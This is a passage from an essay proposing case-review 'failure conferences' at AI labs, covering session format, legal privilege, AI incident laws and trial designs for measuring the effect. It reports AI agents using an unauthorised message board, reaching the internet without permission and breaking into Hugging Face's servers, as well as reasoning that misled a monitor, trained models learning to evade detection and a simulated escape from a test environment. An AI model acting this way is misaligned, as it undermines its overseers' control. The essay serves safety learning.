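| 28–32 | The presenter adds a fact. In late May another team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders handling the July incident did not know that the board existed. Participants can revise their answers. |
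| 32–37 | The presenter reveals the outcome. OpenAI restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and internet access, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July. |
| 37–49 | Anyone who took part in the decision can speak first. The group then discusses which evidence should have changed the decision, and how the May sighting could have reached the people who needed it. |
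| 49–56 | The group agrees on up to three actions. |
| 56–60 | Participants write down a current decision of their own that resembles this one. The moderator ends by mentioning a recent piece of good work. |

Restarting was a defensible choice at minute 14. Staff had closed the route they knew about, and OpenAI runs these tests to find out how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs. But the repair addressed only how the agents had gained access, not what they had been using it for. Rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the message board, which was the clearest sign of the larger problem. A cautious participant might have someone read the transcripts first, then restart a few tests under close watch.

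The discussion could lead to a simple rule that someone must find out what the agents were trying to do before restarting them after a breach. The group might also conclude that OpenAI lacked a procedure for passing on the May sighting, in which case better judgment in July would have been only part of the solution.

The order of events is close to the one Chathampally and colleagues recommend, in which the presenter gives only the information available at each point, polls the audience and then reveals the outcome. They support polling largely with research on attention and learning in class. The written probabilities are an addition to their format, and over a year would show participants whether they tend to worry too much or too little.

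A monthly meeting is too slow for emergencies, as AI researchers might reasonably object, and it can't replace alerts and the authority to stop a run. But it could have helped in this case, because more than a month passed between the May sighting and the July decision, and a monthly conference would have met at least once in between. The organisers might not have chosen a single odd observation as a case, though, and a message to the right person would have been faster.

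The conference would take a modest amount of staff time. Ten one-hour sessions a year with 30 people take 300 hours. Even if every case needed a new 35-hour investigation, the total would be 650 hours a year, roughly a third of one full-time job. Most cases should need less investigation because the lab will already have written a postmortem.

### A year's programme

The first year could open with a session on the GPT-4o launch to explain the method. The other nine sessions could cover three lessons, with several different cases for each lesson, as Neal and colleagues' experiments suggest.

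| Lesson | First case | Second case | Third case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether a good result would look the same if the warning were right | A launch despite a tester's objection | A training fault that a reviewer dismissed as a false positive | A launch delayed over a concern that proved groundless |
| Keep looking after finding one plausible cause | Tests restarted after a breach | A model's misconduct blamed on a wrong setting | An outage in which the first explanation was complete |
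| Decide in advance what would make you stop | A safety test skipped to meet a deadline | A near miss that one team kept to itself | Three days of training thrown away after early signs of cheating |

The organisers should mix the rows so participants cannot guess the lesson from the previous month's session. Each row also has one case in which going ahead was right or stopping had a good result, so participants cannot guess the outcome. One or two sessions could be live exercises. For example, staff could receive a realistic alert and have 30 minutes to find out whether it is false, as OpenAI's new rule requires.

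### Differences from hospitals

A busy surgical department has complications to discuss every week, but few decisions at an AI lab lead to severe harm that anyone can trace back to them, so labs will depend heavily on near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries routinely collect them. Definitions of an AI incident also differ on whether harm must have happened. The European Union's AI Act counts an event as a "serious incident" only if it has led to harm, so a lab that reviewed only the incidents it must report under that law would miss most of its useful cases.

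Harm from AI may also appear late, or at another company. A surgeon usually finds out within days that a patient is bleeding, but a developer may never hear about a user whom a chatbot encouraged to stop taking medication, or about a fault in a product that another company built on the model. Signs of trouble can be spread across cloud providers, business customers and users, and no single company sees them all. A lab could invite the staff who read user complaints, and reopen a case when new harm is discovered. A decision that looked sound in March may look different in October, and participants would then see how little they had known in the first few weeks.

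Doctors can often compare a decision with accepted practice, but AI developers have no agreed standard for how much unease should delay a launch, or how many signs of cheating justify throwing away training. The moderator therefore cannot mark answers right or wrong. If 25 experienced people split about evenly over whether to restart a test, the lab has learned that it lacks a shared standard, and writing one may be the most useful result of the meeting. The group can still judge a decision by whether the people involved said beforehand what would change their minds.

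Technical lessons in AI go out of date quickly, so each record should name the model and tools it concerns, and the organisers should set a date to check whether the lesson still applies. An outdated warning about one model's behaviour could do harm if staff keep looking for the old fault.

### Transcripts and AI agents

At some labs, AI agents now write most of the code, so many future cases will involve an agent's decisions as well as a person's. An agent leaves a transcript of what it saw, what it wrote while reasoning and what it did. The transcript is a better case record than a doctor's memory or a patient's chart, because the agent produced it while working and nobody has edited it since.

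Staff can also re-run a transcript from a chosen point, as Anthropic did when it investigated its models' intrusions. At a conference, participants could predict how an agent would respond to a clearer warning, then check their predictions against 50 re-runs. Surgeons can't repeat an operation with one fact changed in this way. Google's search engineers similarly ask everyone to predict the effects before they overload part of a test system. The conference exercise would test how well staff understand the agents they supervise, and supervising agents is becoming a large part of their work.

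A long transcript may contain thousands of actions, so someone has to choose extracts, and hindsight can distort that choice. The presenter should show an agent's actions before its written reasoning, because such reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor. Sidhu and colleagues warn that current agents' memory systems may not record enough for an investigation, and that keeping users' data raises privacy concerns. Mui and colleagues suggest treating a missing log as a fault in its own right, which the review should assign someone to fix.

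The human side of a decision is often recorded less fully than the agent's. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a Google system that uses chat messages, notes and typed commands to reconstruct what engineers did during an incident and which explanations they considered. A lab could use a similar tool to draft a timeline for the presenter. The people involved should check it, since the AI agent that Anthropic used to search its records missed a set of test runs. Google's engineers also recommend keeping an agent that writes code separate from the one that tests it, so that the two do not miss the same problems. The same precaution makes sense when one AI model helps to review another's failure. Mui and colleagues would leave the final classification and the choice of actions to people.

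A lab can also apply lessons from a conference to its agents, and the safest first step is to turn the case into a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model after failures that its existing tests had not covered, then built new tests from those failures. OpenAI reports that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. Google tests its incident-handling agents every night on recent incidents, and guides one of them with examples of how experts investigated similar problems.

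Adding a lesson to an agent's instructions is quick, but the agent may lose track of it. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Anthropic's reminder about which systems were in scope worked much better when Mythos 5 had just read it.

Training could have a more lasting effect, but it carries more risk. A model trained to avoid one kind of detectable misconduct may learn to avoid detection instead, and Anthropic adjusted a monitor it uses during training to reduce this danger. The company also deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. A lab that reuses failed tasks for training should therefore repair them first. It should also keep some cases out of training, because a model trained on a case may pass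 a test on it without having learned anything general.

Once agents can learn from failures in these ways, people may have less reason to practise. Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it counterproductive to preserve manual skills artificially as AI takes over routine incident response. They have some evidence that AI helps, since a system that suggests likely causes to engineers reduced the average time to contain an incident by 10%. A conference would waste time if it trained people to find faults that agents find faster.

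But the same Google engineers still require human approval for critical operations, and their agent hands a problem to a person when it cannot find the cause or the situation falls outside its limits. People also decide how much freedom each agent gets. As agents take over routine work, people will make fewer decisions, but the remaining ones will tend to be unfamiliar and important, and everyday work will offer less practice in making them. Failure conferences could provide that practice, but this is an inference from how the work is changing, and nobody has yet shown that they do.

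The cases should change accordingly, with fewer about finding a bug and more about whether to believe an agent's report, give the agent more access or stop it. The organisers could also give the lab's own agents each case, cut off at the same point as for the staff, and compare the two sets of answers. If the agents consistently chose better on cases they could not have seen in training, the lab would have good reason to rely on them more and hold fewer conferences. Because AI is improving so quickly, a lab should make this comparison at least once a year.

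## Legal protection, secrecy and the willingness to speak

A failure conference at an AI lab would depend on people admitting to 20 or 30 colleagues that they dismissed a warning or approved something they now regret. They may stay silent because they fear for their jobs, don't want to embarrass a friend, or expect that nothing will change. In the United States, they may also worry that a lawyer will read their words aloud in court. Managers can reduce most of these concerns, but only lawmakers and judges can remove the legal one.

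### Evidence from hospitals

Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, predicted that hospital units with better leadership would have fewer drug errors. Her 1996 study, the best known on this problem and summarised in Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found the opposite. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units by reading charts, visiting daily and collecting confidential reports. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient-days and were higher in units where staff thought better of their nurse manager. The correlation between a unit's error rate and its manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly.

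Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated with coaching at 0.79, compared with 0.31 for errors that also turned up in the charts. If the better-led units had really made more errors, the second correlation should have been high too. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, a nurse in a punitive unit recalled being made to feel "like a two-year-old", while managers in the open units talked about their own mistakes.

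With only eight units, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be chance. Edmondson also acknowledged that the study could not separate errors made from errors detected. Still, the study gives managers a good reason not to assume that a team with no reported failures is safe. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites an extreme case from a Boston hospital, where independent reviewers found about 1,000 errors for each one that staff reported.

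Surveys suggest that most trainee doctors do not find morbidity and mortality conferences punitive, and that anonymity makes them feel a little less so. *The Impact of Anonymity in Emergency Medicine Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Aaronson, Wittels and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,002 residents at 33 US training programmes. Where presenters left out the names of those involved, 4% of residents said the conference felt punitive, compared with 12% where presenters included them. But the two groups were equally willing to submit their own cases (69%). Programmes chose their own format, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and only programmes that volunteered took part.

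*Anonymity Decreases the Punitive Nature of a Departmental Morbidity and Mortality Conference* (Jansson, Schuur and colleagues, 2019) states the main benefit of anonymity in its title. Participants in this study of a single department favoured anonymity, although it did not turn the discussion toward systems. According to Steel and colleagues, anonymity also made no difference to how educational participants thought the conference was. The two studies share several authors, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between separate teams would be.

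Anonymity also has drawbacks. Some residents in the national survey disliked hearing colleagues guess at the reasons for a decision that the person involved was not allowed to explain. *Morbidity and Mortality Conference in Emergency Medicine Residencies* (Aaronson, Wittels and colleagues, 2015) found that only 10% of 151 programmes kept everyone fully anonymous, and its authors disagreed about whether more should. They cite earlier research in which trainees who discussed their errors publicly suffered considerable distress but were more likely to report improving their practice.

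Anonymity can also fail. *Inadequate programming, insufficient communication and non-compliance with the basic principles*, a study of reviews of mothers' deaths in Burkina Faso, found that readers could sometimes use the summaries and attendance lists to work out which team was involved. Secrecy could also go too far. One midwife said the review committee had not told staff the results.

### Peer-review privilege

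A legal privilege lets someone withhold information that a court could otherwise demand. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington refused to make a hospital hand over the minutes of staff meetings that had reviewed a patient's death. It reasoned that doctors would not criticise one another's work candidly if plaintiffs could read the criticism. Nearly every US state now has a law protecting peer review, in which doctors assess their colleagues' care. The laws vary, and a case-review conference may be protected only if it belongs to a formal quality programme. Federal courts often decline to apply these state laws to claims under federal law.

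Congress added a national privilege in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. It covers a hospital's deliberations within its patient safety reporting system, and the reports and analyses it prepares for a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects such material from many hospitals. Neither plaintiffs nor state disciplinary boards can obtain this material or use it as evidence. The act also bars hospitals from punishing staff for reporting in good faith.

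The privilege does not cover medical records, bills or anything else that the hospital keeps separately. A judge can release protected material that contains evidence of a crime, if the evidence is important and unavailable elsewhere. In the case of the bleeding patient, the family's lawyer could still get the chart, the times of the calls and the order for morphine. If the hospital had set up the conference correctly, the lawyer could not get a colleague's remark there that the doctor should have gone to the bedside.

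There is little evidence that privilege makes doctors more candid. In 1999 the lawyer Susan Scheutzow compared US states and found that those with stronger protection for peer review did not have more reported disciplinary action against doctors, but disciplinary action is a poor measure of how openly people talk. In a 2019 survey by the US health department's inspector general, 59% of hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and 80% of those said its feedback had helped prevent harm. These are the hospitals' opinions, and they concern the feedback more than the legal protection. Surgeons held conferences for decades before most of these laws existed, so privilege is not essential, though doctors faced fewer lawsuits then.

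### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their instructions for the approach, and all 92 people on board died. A crew from another airline had narrowly escaped the same mistake six weeks earlier. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, started a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began collecting the reports instead. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call the result the gold standard for voluntary reporting outside a regulator. They attribute pilots' trust largely to NASA's lack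 of power over airlines.

The system protects people who report. NASA removes names and other identifying details from each report, and the FAA may not use the report to punish the person who filed it. A pilot who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. This waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or cases that show a lack of competence, and it is not available to pilots found to have broken a rule in the previous five years. The system gives no immunity from private lawsuits, but a report without a name is of limited use to a plaintiff.

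Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have filed about two million reports, which shows that people will describe their mistakes on these terms, though some probably do so mainly for the waiver. The effect on safety is harder to establish because reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports does not measure how common a problem is, and because there is no comparable aviation system without such reporting to use as a control.

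A conference would benefit from both the hospital privilege, which covers what the group says when it analyses a case, and the aviation system's protection for the person who reports the case.

### Can protection hide wrongdoing?

Critics of peer-review privilege argue that it denies injured people the best evidence of what went wrong. Florida's voters agreed in 2004, when they gave patients a constitutional right to see records of harmful incidents. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the 2005 federal act did not override that right for reports that Florida law required hospitals to keep.

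The usual reply is that privilege should shield deliberation and leave the facts open. This answers much of the objection, because a hospital cannot hide a chart by discussing it at a conference. But a doctor's admission there may be the clearest evidence of negligence, and the family will never hear it. Defenders think the doctor would not have made the admission without the privilege, so the family loses nothing. Whether they are right depends on how much the privilege increases candour, which is where the evidence is weakest.

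The distinction would need care at an AI lab, where the opinions staff held at the time are often among the facts a review must establish. The testers' unease about GPT-4o was an opinion, but they expressed it before the launch and it was relevant to the decision. Any privilege for labs should therefore exclude transcripts, test results and messages written at the time, and cover only the later discussion of them. It should also leave staff free to report wrongdoing to the authorities.

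Wei and Heim observe that few reporting systems both help people learn and hold them accountable, and suggest that the two goals may need separate systems. A lab could likewise send suspected misconduct to investigators instead of the conference.

### AI laws in the United States and Europe

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and many of their duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table gives the rules that matter most for a conference. The EU column covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the EU classifies as posing systemic risk.

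| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 | No annual audit, but the European Commission can evaluate models |
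| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff; anonymous internal channel | No section of its own | Similar to California | The EU's general whistleblower rules, since August 2026 |

The dates for the states come from Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In all three states, a developer must also alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU act has a separate reporting rule for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Sidhu and colleagues give its deadlines as 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. That rule was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most requirements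 for high-risk systems.

Most of a conference's cases would not require a report. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the other two states use the same definition. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's launch of the sycophantic GPT-4o would probably not have qualified.

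None of the four laws shields a lab's internal safety discussions from lawsuits. The state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but that does not stop a plaintiff from seeking them in a lawsuit. California's law and New York's (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) expressly preserve existing rights and remedies. New York and Illinois do not let private citizens sue for violations of their AI laws, but an injured person can still sue for negligence. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that the company had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing. A record of employees discussing whether a launch was too hasty would be valuable evidence in such a case.

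The laws could even make candour riskier. All three states can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own published safety framework. If a conference concluded that the lab had broken its framework, the minutes would be evidence of a violation. The New York office that receives incident reports must consider passing them to the attorney general, who in November 2026 announced a team to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, which might include conference records.

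California's SB 53 probably does not protect an engineer who tells 25 colleagues at a review, "I ignored the alert." Its whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents when they warn a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, about a violation of the act or a substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. Many people at the review, such as product staff, would not be covered employees. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that California's general whistleblower law does not cover contractors, although labs often rely on them for safety testing.

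A lab could still use the anonymous channel to let staff suggest conference cases, as long as it kept these suggestions separate from allegations of wrongdoing. In California and Illinois, large developers must give anyone who uses the channel a monthly update on the investigation and share the disclosures with directors every quarter. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) nonetheless welcomes the protection for internal reporting.

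### Attorney-client privilege

Without a special law, a lab's lawyers might suggest holding the conference under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what employees at any level tell a company's lawyers. The Court also said that the privilege protects the communication but not the underlying facts.

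Attorney-client privilege suits investigations better than teaching. If the main purpose of a monthly meeting is to teach people to make better decisions, inviting a lawyer will not turn it into legal advice. A 2020 ruling shows the danger, although it concerned the related protection for documents prepared for a lawsuit. Lawyers for the bank Capital One had commissioned a report on a data breach, but a court ordered the bank to hand it over because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees and several regulators.

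To keep the privilege, a lab would have to limit attendance to people who needed to be there for the legal advice. That would exclude outside evaluators, other labs, and probably most of the product and training staff who are supposed to learn from the case. The lab would also have to restrict the notes, so the lesson could not circulate freely. The privilege also belongs to the company, so managers could later waive it and give an employee's admission to a prosecutor without the consent of the employee, who took the greatest risk by speaking.

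Labs also can't count on courts to extend the reasoning of *Bredice* to them. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman asked for the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled that routine safety reviews were not privileged. It thought companies had enough reasons to hold such reviews anyway, such as avoiding accidents and the lawsuits that follow. The court may have been right that companies would keep holding the reviews, but people may say less in them.

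A more practical approach is to leave cases likely to end up in court to lawyers and use the conference for the rest. Near misses carry little legal risk because nobody was hurt. US evidence rules also help somewhat, since a plaintiff generally cannot use a repair made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent.

### Trade secrets, shares and launch pressure

A detailed case may reveal how a lab trains its models, which competitors would like to know. The lab can remove technical details that don't affect the decision, but some cases make no sense without sensitive details. It could restrict the full versions of those cases to staff who already have access to the information, and give a wider audience a version that keeps the order of events and the evidence. When labs publish documents under the state laws, they may redact trade secrets but must describe the kind of information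 removed and the reason. Presenters could do the same when they remove details from a case.

Many employees also own shares in the lab, and a delayed launch could make those shares less valuable. For someone with $2 million in shares, a delay that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost $20,000 on paper. That loss could affect how they interpret ambiguous evidence, even though few people would knowingly accept a disaster to avoid it. Pressure from colleagues who have worked for months on a release may have a stronger effect than the money.

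Companies can also use shares to discourage criticism. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them, and said that it had never taken back anyone's shares. Even an unused threat would make it hard for staff to believe that they could speak safely at a review conference.

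### Sharing between labs

The main channel between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing of this kind resembles an airline warning others about a confusing chart. The agreement does not appear to cover what a conference needs most, such as who saw a warning and why they dismissed it.

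Labs also share by publishing. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results, and OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion led Anthropic to search its own records. Anyone can read a public account, but lawyers and communications staff have good reasons to remove the most candid parts.

California must publish anonymised, combined information on critical incidents every year from 2027. New York must do the same from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Exchanging reports could help regulators notice a pattern, but neither the exchange nor the published information would give a lab's staff a case to work through.

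A neutral body could collect cases from several labs, remove the names and write them up for teaching, much as NASA does with pilots' reports. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation because there are few leading labs and their models are well known. Labs would also need advice on competition law, since it is legally much riskier for rivals to agree to delay their products than to share facts about a past fault.

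### Minimum conditions

Lab managers can meet the following conditions under existing law. The list is a judgment based on the hospital and aviation arrangements, and nobody has tested it at a lab.

- A written promise that nothing said at the conference will affect anyone's pay, promotion or job. The promise should exclude deliberate harm, concealment and crime, as the aviation waiver does.
- A separate route for suspected misconduct, and no contract or custom that discourages staff from going to the authorities.
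- Bonuses that do not depend on meeting a launch date, at least for people who test models or approve releases.
- The same promises for contractors, written into their contracts.
- Senior staff who present their own mistakes first, and a report at each meeting on what has changed since the last one.
- A record that contains the facts, the lesson and the agreed actions, but not who said what.

The last condition affects the written answers that participants give before hearing the outcome. The lab could collect these answers anonymously and keep only the totals, but a plaintiff could still tell a jury that 18 of 25 employees would have delayed the launch. The lab should agree on a policy for discarding individual answers with its lawyers in advance, because courts can punish a company that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit.

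Managers cannot promise that the discussion will stay private. Only a law, or a court that recognises a new privilege, could keep it from plaintiffs and state attorneys general, or stop a company from handing over an employee's admission. A law could also protect cases that labs share with one another. Until such protection exists, the moderator should tell participants plainly that a court might order the lab to disclose what they say.

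## How to measure whether it works

A lab could meet all these conditions and still not know whether its conference improves anyone's decisions. Training that sounds sensible can have little effect or even do harm, as studies of phishing training show. In this training, employers send staff imitations of the e-mails criminals use to steal passwords, and anyone who clicks the link sees a training page. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) reports an eight-month experiment in which a Californian health system randomly assigned 19,789 employees to one of four kinds of training or to none. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a study of another large organisation, employees who saw a training page went on to click more often than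 those who did not (3,593 clicks against 3,087).

A lab therefore needs a comparison group, measures that could reveal harm, and a decision in advance about what result would count as failure.

### A measure for each Kirkpatrick level

| Level | Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Attendance and session ratings | People can enjoy a session without learning from it |
| Learning | Correct decisions on unseen cases | People may know what to do and not do it at work |
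| Behaviour | Concerns raised, tests added, launches delayed for cause | Staff may produce more of whatever managers count |
| Results | Failures that repeat a cause already discussed | Serious failures are too rare to show a trend |

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect but the least informative. At Michigan, ratings were so high before the new slide template that they had little room to rise, which Dermody and colleagues call a ceiling effect. Attendance can be just as uninformative. In the Californian experiment, more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. A lab could instead count the people who submit a written decision at each conference.

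Behaviour is more important but needs careful definitions. A concern should count only if someone wrote it down before the outcome was known. An added test should address a named hazard and run before release. A launch delay is "for cause" if the person responsible recorded the evidence that prompted it and what would end it. Even with these definitions, higher counts are not always better, because staff will raise trivial concerns if managers reward them for raising concerns, and a team whose models are sound has no reason to delay a launch.

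Incident reports are also hard to interpret, because staff file more of them when they are more candid. Outside evaluators at a lab could look for problems themselves, as the investigators in Edmondson's hospital study did. They could read a random sample of test runs and release records, list the hazards they find, and check how many staff had already raised. Suppose they find 20 hazards in the first year, of which staff had raised 8, and 15 in the second, of which staff had raised 9. Reports rose slightly, but the evaluators found fewer hazards and staff had raised 60% of them, up from 40%.

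The obvious measure of results is how often the lab repeats a failure that the conference has discussed. Each repeat is worth investigating, since it may reveal that nobody carried out an agreed action. But counting serious failures would take far too long to show an effect. If a lab had four a year and the conference halved that number, the lab would need about 12 years of records before the change and 12 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

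Medical researchers have the same problem. Zanin, Poletto and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of simulation on patient outcomes*, found only 16 studies of whether simulation training helps children and newborns in intensive care. Deaths and severe adverse events were often too rare for a study to detect a change. Only three of the studies were randomised, and the two that randomised whole hospitals or maternity units had less impressive results than many of the before-and-after studies.

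### Decision files with planted flaws

The most useful measure for a trial is a set of realistic decision files. Each file contains material like what staff see before a decision, such as evaluation results, testers' comments, monitoring alerts and a release plan. Some files contain a planted flaw. The participant has 40 minutes to decide whether to go ahead, hold back or run a particular check first, and writes down the reasons.

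For example, a case file might describe a team that wants to release a coding agent on Thursday, after its safety score rose from 94% to 96%. A log near the end of the file shows that the scoring program counts crashed runs as safe, and that crashes have increased from 2% of runs to 40%. Among the runs that finished, the agent behaved safely in about 93%, compared with 94% for the old version, so the higher score comes from the crashes. The file contains no instruction to look at them. The ethical scenarios that McNamara and colleagues gave to software developers did not require them to find the problem unprompted.

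A lab should test its staff again some months after the last session, because the benefit of training may fade. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a similar test at the medical journal BMJ, in which 607 reviewers each received three papers with nine major and five minor errors inserted. On average they found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had only a small effect. Soon after it, the trained groups found nearly one more major error than the control group, but six months later there was no sign of a benefit.

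The trained reviewers also became more likely to recommend rejection. Because every paper contained serious errors, the trial could not show whether they had become more discerning or merely harsher. To avoid this problem, about half of a lab's files should be sound but contain a few odd details that turn out to be harmless. Suppose that staff initially hold back 60% of the flawed releases and 20% of the sound ones, so that 70% of their decisions are correct. If training only makes them more cautious, they might hold back 80% and 40%, and 70% of their decisions would still be correct. If they learn to tell the two apart, they might hold back 75% and 20%, and 77.5% of their decisions would be correct.

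The evaluators should set the scoring criteria before anyone takes the test. In the coding agent case, a participant might earn one point for noticing the crashes, another for explaining why they undermine the safety score, and a third for proposing a check that could settle the matter. The evaluators would score the participant's decision separately.

A lab can base its marking on medical trials. In *Randomized prospective trial to detect and distinguish between medication nonadherence, drug-drug interactions*, which used simulated patients, two trained physicians independently marked each answer against 61 to 74 criteria, and a third settled disagreements. None of them knew which group the participant was in. The lab should use outside experts and give them typed answers without names, teams or dates. It should first remove phrases such as "as we discussed in March", which would reveal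 who had attended a conference. An AI model could do a first round of marking if the experts also mark a random sample and the model stays the same throughout.

The correct decision is harder to establish because AI developers have few agreed standards. The evaluators could show each file, with its flaw pointed out, to seven outside experts and keep it only if at least six independently make the same decision. This rule makes the scores easier to defend, but it excludes the most debatable decisions, which may be the ones a conference helps with most.

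### Building and validating the files

The evaluators can base files on real decisions from several companies, changing the product, the numbers and the order of events. Each file should test a lesson from the programme in an unfamiliar setting. A pilot with 20 to 30 people outside the trial would identify files that nearly everyone gets right or nearly everyone gets wrong. Those files are of little use for comparing groups.

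Even files that look alike can differ greatly in difficulty. In the Californian phishing experiment, the share of recipients who clicked on a fake e-mail ranged from 1.8% to 30.8%. The e-mail with the highest rate was about holiday policy, while one on the similar theme of enrolling for benefits had a rate of only 7.6%. If a lab used easier files at the end of the year, its staff would seem to have improved even if they had learned nothing. To avoid this, the lab could divide the files into two sets. Half of each team would take set A before the programme and set B afterwards, and the other half would take them in reverse order.

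Each person should work through several case files, because performance on one case doesn't reliably predict performance on another. John Peabody, who led a study of written cases for doctors, gives the example of a doctor who cares well for patients with depression but struggles to treat heart failure.

The main question is whether people who do well on written cases also do well at work. Medical researchers have tested this by sending trained actors to doctors' clinics, unannounced, to pose as patients. They compared what the doctors did with the same doctors' answers to matching written cases. The table shows the percentage of recommended steps the doctors took, as measured by each method.

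| Study | Actors' reports | Written cases | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), 20 doctors | 76.2% | 71.0% | 65.6% |
| UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004), 116 doctors | 73% | 68% | 63% |

In both studies, the written cases came closer to the actors' reports than the medical records did. However, the second study's leader had helped to develop the written-case method, and later research elsewhere was much less encouraging. In *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* (2017), Sylvia, Xue and colleagues sent actors posing as patients with classic symptoms of tuberculosis to rural clinics and hospitals. The doctors managed only 41% of these visits correctly. When the researchers tested doctors' knowledge using the same case,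 the rate was 45 percentage points higher, a difference they call the "know-do gap".

A trial could still measure the differences between groups accurately if every group did better on paper than at work by the same amount. But a conference could widen this gap by teaching people to write good answers without changing what they do at work.

A lab should check for this by planting a few flaws in ordinary work. For instance, evaluators could put a faulty test report into the normal review queue, with one designated person who knows about it and withdraws it before anyone relies on it. Staff should agree in advance that this may happen at some point in the year, as the doctors did. If people who score high on the files are no better at catching these faults, the lab should stop using the files as its main measure. It should never tamper with a live safety control, and it should plant very few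 flaws, because too many would teach staff to assume that a real fault is another exercise. Claude Mythos 5 made a similar mistake during Anthropic's tests.

### Keeping staff from learning the test

The outside evaluators should write and store the files, and the people who run the conferences and lectures should not see them. Otherwise those people may teach the answers without meaning to. All teams should take the test within the same few days, and nobody should learn the answers until the trial ends. The files also need to stay out of the lab's internal search tools and its models' training data.

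These precautions may fail, so the evaluators should hold back two files of known difficulty until the last day of testing. If participants do much worse on these than on files their colleagues took earlier in the week, somebody has probably shared the answers.

People in the conference group will have practised writing down decisions every month, so they could score higher simply because they know the format. Giving everyone two practice files at the start would reduce this advantage. The evaluators could also include an exercise in a different form, such as a live alert that participants have 30 minutes to investigate.

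### A trial with three groups

The evaluators would randomly assign whole teams to one of three groups for a year. The first group would attend ten one-hour case conferences. The second would attend ten one-hour lectures on the same lessons. The third would go on a waiting list and later receive the better programme. Everyone would complete decision files before the programme, at the end and six months after that. The main outcome would be the share of correct decisions at the end of the programme.

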